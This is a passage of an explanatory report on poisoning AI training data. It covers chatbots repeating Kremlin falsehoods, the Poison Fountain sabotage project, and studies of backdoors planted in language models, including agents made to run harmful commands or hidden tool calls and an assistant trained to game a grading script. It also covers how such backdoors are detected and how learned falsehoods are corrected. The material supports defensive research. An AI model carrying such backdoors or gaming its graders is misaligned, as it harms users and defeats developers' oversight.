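| Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots | Mostly obscure claims, some well-known ones | 416 | 5% |
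| Marchl and colleagues, Claude only | Recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods, asked as a typical user might | 20 | 15% |
| Greene and Shapiro, five models | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% on Kremlin narratives |
| GDI, two models | Data voids | 256 | About 70% |

The two large audits use different definitions as well as different questions. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer also casts doubt on it. Of the answers counted as repeating a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Counting only answers that present the claim as true lowers the rates to about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which is still well above the other audit's figure.

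NewsGuard calls Claude's 15% rate a sharp increase from seven earlier audits, in which Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources 4% of the time. The 15% is three answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

### Claims about events that never happened

Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and research to fill voids with reliable text. That should work for real subjects that reporters have neglected. Filling a void is harder when a propagandist has created it by inventing an event, because people rarely publish articles to say that something didn't happen.

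One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported its capture, but no mainstream outlet had covered it because, according to GDI, it hadn't happened. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes answered that Russia had taken the town and sometimes that there was no evidence of this. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. An answer like Claude's protects the user even when no accurate page exists, because it depends on noticing that every source traces back to one side.

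Blocking bad sites is of limited help because claims spread beyond the sites that first carry them. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on search results from those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number agreeing with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK.

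Paywalls and blocks on crawlers can leave a chatbot with little to read on a subject that reporters have covered thoroughly, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey remain freely available, as FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes.

### Poison Fountain

Some people want to damage AI models in general rather than spread a particular claim. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says it wants to damage it, Futurism reports. A source inside the project told the technology news site *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The source argued that nobody can stop the technology because it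 has already spread around the world, and that weapons are the only option left.

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has affected any model. Some site owners may be limiting its reach by using *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin that adds the links to discussion forums but by default marks the poisoned pages as off-limits to crawlers. Common Crawl obeys such requests, so only crawlers that ignore them would collect the buggy code, which would then have to get past the model developer's filters.

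Poison Fountain takes inspiration from research suggesting that a small amount of poisoned data can compromise a model, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. But the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. If Poison Fountain's bugs have nothing in common, they are closer to the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments, which did less harm than a consistent false rule.

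Saboteurs have succeeded more visibly with search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit forum that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### Writing for AI readers

People who write for AI in good faith rely on the same openness of the web. In a HeraldNet column, which came out in January 2025 as *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, the economist Tyler Cowen urged readers to teach the models. He uses language models at least ten times as much as he uses Google and expects many others to do the same. If they do, influencing a model even slightly would affect a great many people.

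Gwern argues for starting early because, if later models learn from text that earlier ones wrote, "your text can change the trajectory at the start" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?*, 2024). Gwern also publishes well-documented code so that models will become more useful for Gwern's own projects. Goedecke wants to start early for similar reasons, but only to spread ideas to human readers, and thinks it is pointless to write in the hope of shaping a model's personality.

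The argument for starting early has some theoretical support. In a chain of models, random errors partly cancel but a consistent bias accumulates, so a consistent good influence might also accumulate. But this only works if the text affects the first model, and a single essay may not.

Scott Alexander objected that one essay on a subject like religion is too small a share of the corpus to matter. But he also mentions in Astral Codex Ten that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts. Both can be true if few other people have written about the subjects of those posts. The referrals don't show that GPT learned about the posts in training, since it may have found them by searching.

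Authors also can't find out whether a commercial developer used their page seven times, once or not at all.

A more serious objection is that propagandists and advertisers can follow the same advice. Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind, in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. Publishing more in places that crawlers can reach helps whoever publishes the most. Honest authors have an advantage mainly on subjects that many of them cover independently, because they can agree on the facts without coordinating, whereas somebody has to keep a falsehood consistent. That advantage disappears when only one or two people write about a subject.

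The aftermath of the hot-dog hoax is the closest thing to a measured case of accurate pages changing chatbots' answers. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* gives the answers its reporter got when asking again after the story had spread. Google's summary now said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions. When the reporter pressed for real information, it attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

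The links suggest that the accurate coverage helped, at least with ChatGPT. But Google and OpenAI had also just been publicly embarrassed, and either could have changed its system in response. Accurate coverage can also backfire. Germain thinks his BBC article helped the fake page beat its rival, and Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda network could push its sites up in search results.

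Researchers could measure how much accurate pages help by identifying a few hundred data voids, publishing accurate pages on a random half, and comparing chatbots' answers on the two halves before and after. No such experiment seems to have been published.

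## Backdoors, and why more clean text may not weaken them

Backdoors are the hardest case for the premise that adding good text weakens the influence of bad text. Accurate pages about Dorvane counteract the false ones because the two contain conflicting information about the same drug. Hardly any ordinary text contains a backdoor's trigger, so there is usually nothing to counteract the poison. In most experiments, adding clean text made little difference to a backdoor, and in a few it made the backdoor stronger.

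### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. The documents paired a trigger with gibberish, as in Anthropic's SUDO example.

Models normally received about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest ones 260 billion tokens and the smallest 12 billion. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. They worked at every model size, though the attack should have been much weaker in the large models if the share of poison decided the outcome. The researchers compared the perplexity of what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 by the end of training with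 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Larger models might learn faster, as Chang and colleagues found with facts, and this could hide a real effect of dilution. So Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest model sizes on half and on twice the usual number of tokens. At each size, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the backdoor.

They found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They continued pretraining Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's strength depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It made little difference whether Pythia had completed a quarter of its original training or nearly all of it before the poisoning began.

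Clean data was no better a defence in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. At every dataset size, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time. According to the formula the researchers fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, had a much larger effect. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

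### Why the share of the corpus matters so little

Suppose that 250 pages in a corpus contain the phrase "amber lantern", that unsafe code follows it on all of them, and that no other page contains it. A model that matches frequencies would learn

P(unsafe code | "amber lantern") = 250 / 250 = 1.

Adding a million or even a billion good pages on history and physics wouldn't change either number. The premise that a model learns from relative amounts can still be right, but the amounts that matter are those within the text that contains the trigger, and the attacker wrote all of that text. If the attacker had picked a more common phrase, other people's pages would contain it too. If 750 harmless pages also mentioned amber lanterns, for example, the probability would fall to 25%.

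This calculation doesn't explain why 100 documents fail. A model has to see a pattern several times to learn it, even if nothing contradicts it. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on the number of separate training steps that include poison, because packing more poisoned examples into each step made each example less effective.

Clean text could also weaken a backdoor indirectly, because learning anything new changes parameters that the backdoor depends on. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean text alone, the backdoor faded slowly. In one run it declined roughly logarithmically, much as facts were forgotten in Chang and colleagues' measurements. The speed also varied with how Souly's team had spread the poison, in ways they could not explain. The model quickly stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger,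 which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

In fine-tuning, clean data weakened the backdoor much more when it came after the poison. When all the poisoned examples came first, following them with 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The backdoor still worked when the poison was mixed evenly through a dataset of the same size. An attacker who publishes on the web can't choose when a model trains on a page, but random placement spreads the poison throughout pretraining, so some of it will come late.

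### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and the 72 models in Souly and colleagues' study were small by current standards and had no post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

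Earlier experiments had tested whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived, and in some models it worked on every prompt. A backdoor that made models repeat their private instructions also survived, as did false comparisons planted without a trigger.

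After safety training, models with a backdoor meant to make them comply with harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger present. One plausible reason is that safety training consists largely of refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter this backdoor, whereas nothing in it discourages gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that their models were too weak to learn coherent harmful answers. The models had been trained on only about 5% of a full corpus and often produced broken text when the trigger was present.

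The two studies' results are roughly consistent on how much poison a gibberish backdoor requires. In the 2024 experiments, the backdoor clearly survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens (about a million), but not when it made up a tenth of that (about 100,000). The 420,000 poisoned tokens in the later study fall between those amounts.

More complex behaviours seem to need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to create agents that run a harmful command on a user's computer when a trigger appears. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, poisoning only the pretraining data, and then applied a full set of clean post-training stages, including reinforcement learning. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the command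 at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

That dose was roughly 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the rate was zero in every run. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4% in the main tests. Results at these low doses come from single runs and vary a lot. One model with 50,000 poisoned documents scored 0.8%, while a smaller model with the same number and less clean text scored 20.8%, so it is hard to tell whether clean text diluted this backdoor. At the full dose, though, the attack worked better on larger models, which suggests that scale alone doesn't protect against it.

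The number of poisoned examples needed also rises for harder behaviours in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model use its software tools in hidden ways. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data again mattered little, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. So the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and other backdoors have their own minimums.

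Results on whether post-training removes backdoors are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an agent's backdoor from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. In a variant of the test, reinforcement learning then raised the rate in the larger model from 51% to 70%. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that clean reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor that almost never activates, if the planted behaviour earns a reward.

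### When clean examples make a backdoor stronger

Clean data can also help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own. Adding clean examples of the same kind could then produce a backdoor. The title refers to the homeopathic claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its 5,000 answers contained numbers and no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can still pick up a trait from such data if another copy of the same model wrote it, which is called subliminal learning. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 lists never answered questions in German.

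Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, so that poisoned lists made up less than 5% of the data. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, led to German answers at most 4.0% of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared.

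In a second experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 600 requests from "Michael" for the name of a bird, each answered with an outdated name from a 19th-century book. Training on such answers can make a model talk as if it were living in the 19th century, even about other subjects. When Qwen3-8B was trained on only these examples, 8.1% of its answers to Michael showed this effect. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the figure was 71.9%. A language model judged which answers counted, and the researchers found its judgments lenient.

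The third experiment involved harmful behaviour. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told an assistant to care only about passing the grading script, and the assistant gamed the criterion for the task instead of doing the task properly. This system prompt was the trigger. In the clean examples, the model gave its own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as ones that encouraged harm. Before any of this training, 4.3% of answers were misaligned.

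| What the researchers measured | Trigger present, poison only | Trigger present, with similar clean examples | Trigger absent, with similar clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% | Rare |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The rise in misaligned answers is smaller than the others but in one way more striking, because the number of bad examples fell. Every training set in that experiment had 970 examples. In the mixture with 20% poison, good examples replaced all but about 194 of the bad ones, yet the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger more than doubled. The last row of the table is from a small image classifier whose trigger was a white patch in the corner of the image, which suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to language models.

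The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones to produce this effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. General instruction data had no effect in the bird-name experiment either. The results were less clear in the misalignment experiment, where one set of general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, compared with 6.7% for poison alone, and a set of mathematics problems gave 6.0%. Each setting had only three runs, so the 9.7% is weak evidence that unrelated data alone can produce the effect.

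Clean data sometimes hides a working backdoor rather than strengthening it. When the researchers used risky financial advice as the poison, the model became misaligned without any clean data, and adding general instruction data mostly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. *SilentCall* also describes benign data keeping the backdoor hidden until the trigger appears. This makes a defender's job harder, because a model that misbehaves all the time is easy to catch.

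### A worked example with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, a single name. These examples alone don't show which of the two goes with the unusual behaviour. Training links the behaviour mostly to the task, because the task is a much stronger signal than the name and so requires a smaller change to the model. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

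Give the task a weight *w*<sub>t</sub> and the trigger a weight *w*<sub>g</sub>. The model's predicted response is the sum of the weights for whichever features are present, where 1 means the full planted behaviour and 0 means none. There are 100 poisoned examples with both features and a target of 1, and *n* clean examples with only the task and a target of 0. Training chooses the weights that minimise

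100(1 − *w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>g</sub>)² + *n* *w*<sub>t</sub>² + 1 × *w*<sub>t</sub>² + 9 × *w*<sub>g</sub>².

The first two terms are the errors on the poisoned and clean examples. The last two are penalties that keep the model close to where it started, and relying on the trigger costs nine times as much as relying on the task. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *w*<sub>t</sub> = 9*w*<sub>g</sub> / (*n* + 1) and

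*w*<sub>g</sub> = 1 / (1 + 9/100 + 9/(*n* + 1)).

| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight | Response to task and trigger together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

When a user called Michael asks for a short story, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the response equals the trigger weight. Adding clean examples to the same 100 poisoned ones raises that weight from 0.10 to 0.91. On prompts with both the trigger and the task, like the poisoned examples, the response falls slightly, so someone who tested the model only on number lists would conclude that dilution had helped.

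Unrelated clean examples contain neither feature, so they add nothing to the expression and leave the trigger weight at 0.10. The formula also shows why an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With only three, the trigger weight could never exceed 0.25, however many clean examples there were.

The size of the effect depends on the unequal penalties. If both were 1, the poisoned examples alone would split the association evenly, giving the trigger a weight of 0.50, and adding 100 clean examples would raise that weight to 0.98. Measurements inside the German-answering models fit the researchers' account. In a model trained only on poison, prompts shifted the internal activity slightly towards the pattern for German whether or not they mentioned Michael. After training on the mixture, prompts with his name shifted it strongly and other prompts hardly at all.

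The regression leaves some results unexplained. It implies that poison alone can never work, but one model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. It also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters, but the German effect vanished when the researchers switched to a simpler optimiser.

The same formula may help explain why clean text had so little effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Going from 1,000 clean examples to an unlimited number raises the trigger weight by less than 0.01. A web corpus already has so much text without the trigger that another million pages can hardly add to the contrast a model needs. If that is right, people who publish good writing on the web are unlikely to strengthen a backdoor. The danger is greater for developers who assemble fine-tuning sets of a few thousand examples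 from different sources. They might test one source on its own, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues have tested only fine-tuning, mostly of two small models on poison they made themselves, so it is unknown how often this happens by accident.

### Looking for a backdoor

Correcting a backdoor directly requires knowing its trigger, so much recent research tries to recover the trigger from a finished model. To test such methods, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*. *ToxScreen* assumes a defender who has the model's parameters and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the trigger nor the training data.

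A brute-force method worked best. It inserted about 24,000 tokens into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list. A defender who suspected that the trigger was a pair of tokens would have 576 million combinations to try. More sophisticated methods, which used the model's parameters to guide the search, never recovered the trigger but kept finding other strings that made the model misbehave. This can still be useful, because Hughes and colleagues found that a model unusually easy to manipulate this way may have been poisoned.

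Another approach relies on models memorising their poisoned examples. A tester lets the model write freely and looks for traces of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and a tester would easily have overlooked it, but it stood out when the researchers compared the model with a second one.

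Some poisoned behaviour has no trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a scanner ranked the true trigger first in a publicly released backdoored model, but it flagged none of 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers on whole categories of task. The text it extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person who knew what to look for might have noticed.

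Researchers can also look for backdoors inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found patterns of internal activity that distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Removing some of these patterns suppressed the planted behaviour, a switch to French or German. However, the researchers found the patterns using triggers they already knew. Some patterns that revealed the trigger also had no control over the behaviour, so a pattern that detects a backdoor can't necessarily be used to disable it.

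### What does weaken a backdoor

In the two-feature example, harmless text that contains the trigger works well against the backdoor. Each such example has a target of 0 and adds to the penalty on the trigger weight, so it corrects the backdoor rather than diluting it. With 1,000 clean examples of the task already present, adding 100 harmless examples that contain the trigger would cut the trigger weight from 0.91 to 0.45, and adding 1,000 would cut it to 0.08.

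Developers can often weaken a backdoor if they know the behaviour it produces, even if they don't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, none of which needed the trigger. Training on 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, even when as many as 180 poisoned examples had been used to plant it. Similar training on Pythia brought the rate almost to zero. This fits the failure of the backdoor for harmful requests in the 2024 study, since safety training discourages complying with such requests whether or not a trigger is present. Developers are therefore better protected against the kinds of misbehaviour that post-training already covers than against kinds nobody anticipated.

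Removing poisoned documents before training is far more effective than diluting them. No amount of added clean text stopped 250 gibberish documents from working, but a filter that caught 150 of them would leave 100, which was too few to work. Rewriting the corpus could do even more. In Graf and colleagues' test, 6.7% of triggers survived paraphrasing. At that rate, only about 17 of the 250 documents would keep their triggers. An attacker could respond by publishing 15 times as many documents or by choosing a trigger that reads like ordinary prose. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that, before mixing fine-tuning examples from different sources, developers remove features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, so that these can't become accidental triggers. They haven't tested this.

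A developer can block an agent's harmful actions even if the backdoor remains. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, restricting what an agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky steps. The detection system in *SilentCall* caught every hidden tool call in a test of about 10,000 calls, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. Developers can use such checks without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

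How well any of this works on the largest commercial models is uncertain, and their developers rarely publish such tests. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant a few harmless backdoors of different strengths in their own pretraining data. The developers would know the triggers, so they could check after each stage of training which backdoors remained.

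## Correcting a falsehood the model has already learned

A false claim is easier to correct than a backdoor in one respect, because anyone who comes across it knows what to contradict. But corrections usually come late. When someone notices a model's output describing Dorvane as safe with alcohol, the model has already learned the claim, and the developer has to decide what to train the model on next.

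In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that a model can answer a question correctly after a repair and still fail at a task that depends on the answer. The obvious way to test a repair, asking the same question again, would miss this failure.

### A guessing game about capitals

Tian and Rizoiu continued training existing models on short statements about countries, some of which named a false capital, such as Berlin for France. They then tested the models with a game that uses a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model isn't shown the board. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. Each city on the board has its own pattern of yes and no answers, and a simple program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single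 wrong answer can't change the result. Picking a city at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The game never appeared in training, and the program's rule is fixed, so the program's choice can change only if the model's answers do.

After training on 1,000 false statements about each chosen capital, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons with the true one. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of matching models trained on true statements. Other errors also became more common, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. One model's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 percentage points, and false capitals accounted for only 10.3 of those points.

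Direct questions can also make a model seem less affected by the falsehood than it is. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice turned into the false capital.

Whether a learned falsehood affects a model's answer depends largely on whether the task makes the model state it. When the researchers asked one model trained on a false capital for Chile which currency people use in Chile's capital, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro.

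### Leaving the falsehood out or stating the truth

In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models did not forget a falsehood when they were trained further on text that didn't contain it. The researchers took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for another 2,048 steps on geography statements about other countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

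Training on the true statements worked far better than training on other countries for the same number of steps. It led models to choose the true capital in 163 of 165 direct comparisons, compared with 14 of 165 for the other models.

Smaller tests on two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, had similar results. After training on fresh, unrelated text, one model still gave the false capital for 11 of the 12 countries, and the other for all 12. After training on true statements, both gave the correct capital for all 12. They did not return to the false capitals during a further 512,000 tokens of training on text that never mentioned the countries.

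Dilution helped even less here than against the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which did fade, though slowly. One reason may be that false statements made up about 35% of the training text in some of the falsehood experiments, a far larger share than a falsehood on the web could reach.

### Whether the truth was there all along

Correcting a model's direct answer did not always restore its ability to use that answer. Tian and Rizoiu compared two versions of the experiment. In one, false statements replaced the true ones, so the data for this stage of training contained only false capitals for 11 countries. In the other, the data contained 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones for each country. Both groups of models then received the same amount of training on the true capitals.

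| | False statements had replaced true ones | False statements had stood beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons favouring the true capital after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |

Strangely, the correction fixed the direct answers of the models in the first column but made them play the game badly. They had played it well before the correction, presumably because they could still draw on what they had learned in pretraining. Afterward, their answers in the game were almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They did not fall back on the false capitals, which came up in only 25 of 825 games.

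Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction, so extra training alone doesn't explain the collapse. Tian and Rizoiu don't know the cause, and propose experiments that would change one condition at a time.

The second column suggests that true statements are worth having in the data while a model is learning the falsehood, even if they are outnumbered and the model gives the false answer anyway, because they seem to help a later correction. The correction was still incomplete, since the corrected models preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than models that had never learned the false one. When the researchers told the models to play as if the false capital were right, the corrected models chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the others.

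This evidence is thin. The correction results in the table come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and three training runs for each version. The two versions also differed in other ways. In the first, for instance, the false capitals were the true capitals of other countries in the same set. Tian and Rizoiu therefore don't credit the better result to the true statements alone. They had planned to test the first version on nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six, even the clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In two more, some clean models lost the ability during the correction, so the researchers couldn't blame the earlier falsehoods.

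Further training on a narrow topic can make a model worse at other tasks, whether the text is true or false. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on a false capital for Spain scored 4.39 points lower on an exam covering 57 subjects, but a matching model trained on the true capital lost only 0.31 points less. A developer who corrects one fact at a time should therefore check what else has changed.

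People who publish on the open web can rarely repair a finished model. A correction published today can at best enter the training data of a later one. If the developer trains that model from scratch, the false pages and the correction will appear in the same long stage of training, which is closer to the second column than to the first. This doesn't guarantee a good result, since Krestnikov's small models were trained on such a mixture and still showed no preference for the truth over most of the coherent false rules.

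### How much false text it takes to flip a known fact

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which may contain false claims about things the model already knows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured how much of this text has to be false before the model changes its answer. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest land animal. They trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about these facts, written in styles such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

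| Share of the texts that were false | Answers that gave the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither the true nor the false version, whatever the share of false text. So with equal numbers of true and false texts, the models gave the correct answer at least about as often as the false one. True text in the update clearly protects the facts, and what the models learned in their original pretraining probably helps too. Common and concrete facts were easier to replace with false ones than specialised facts were, so a model can lose a fact even if it has seen it many times.

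Models often kept their preference for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a short one. With only false texts, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who tests a few facts early in an update could therefore find nothing wrong and still end up with a damaged model.

Churina and colleagues report reversing up to 56.8% of the flips without any retraining. They ran a clean model and a damaged one on the same question, then copied the clean model's internal activity at one layer into the damaged model just before it answered. This helps locate the change, but it isn't a practical repair because it requires a clean model and has to be repeated for every question. The method worked best near the last layers, where copying a model's internal activity comes close to copying its answer, so the 56.8% probably overstates how much of the original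 knowledge was still intact.

The copying helped less when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. This was true of both models where the researchers measured it, and the pattern was stronger in the larger one. If retraining works the same way, which they didn't test, an early correction would be easier than a late one.

### A number that faded and a story that stayed

Most misinformation is a story with several parts, unlike a question about a country's capital, which has one right answer. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The posts were wrong about both the number and the offence. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind over the fires, and 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

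Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Another copy received corrected versions of the same passages in the same places, and a third received only neutral text. They trained three models of each kind and asked each model 12 questions about the fires, 10 of which didn't mention arson.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 for models trained on the neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false stories.

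A second experiment tested the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but correctly described the people as charged never led to the false story. A fact-checker who corrects only the figure would leave the main falsehood in place.

The model gave the false figure of 183 less often as training went on, but decisions based on its replies did not improve. The researchers asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, treating each check as a decision. The true figure is below both. Between an early checkpoint and the final one, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. Most of the early ones changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds,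 and wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

The corrected posts did a good deal better than the false ones, though they were far from perfect.

| Training text | Answers with the arrest story | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong decisions at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
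| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

The models trained on corrected posts mostly described the offence correctly but often gave the wrong number, such as 14. None of the final models gave 24 when asked for the number. The neutral models probably made so few errors about the number because they seldom mentioned one. The corrected posts replaced the false ones, so the experiment measures how much good text helps when a model reads it instead of bad text. It doesn't show how much the same posts would have helped after the model had read the false ones.

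Putting the correction in the prompt worked better. When the question explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts repeated the arrest story, although three still gave a wrong number. An accurate page found through search could help a chatbot in the same way, even if the falsehood remains in its parameters.

### Labelling a falsehood as false

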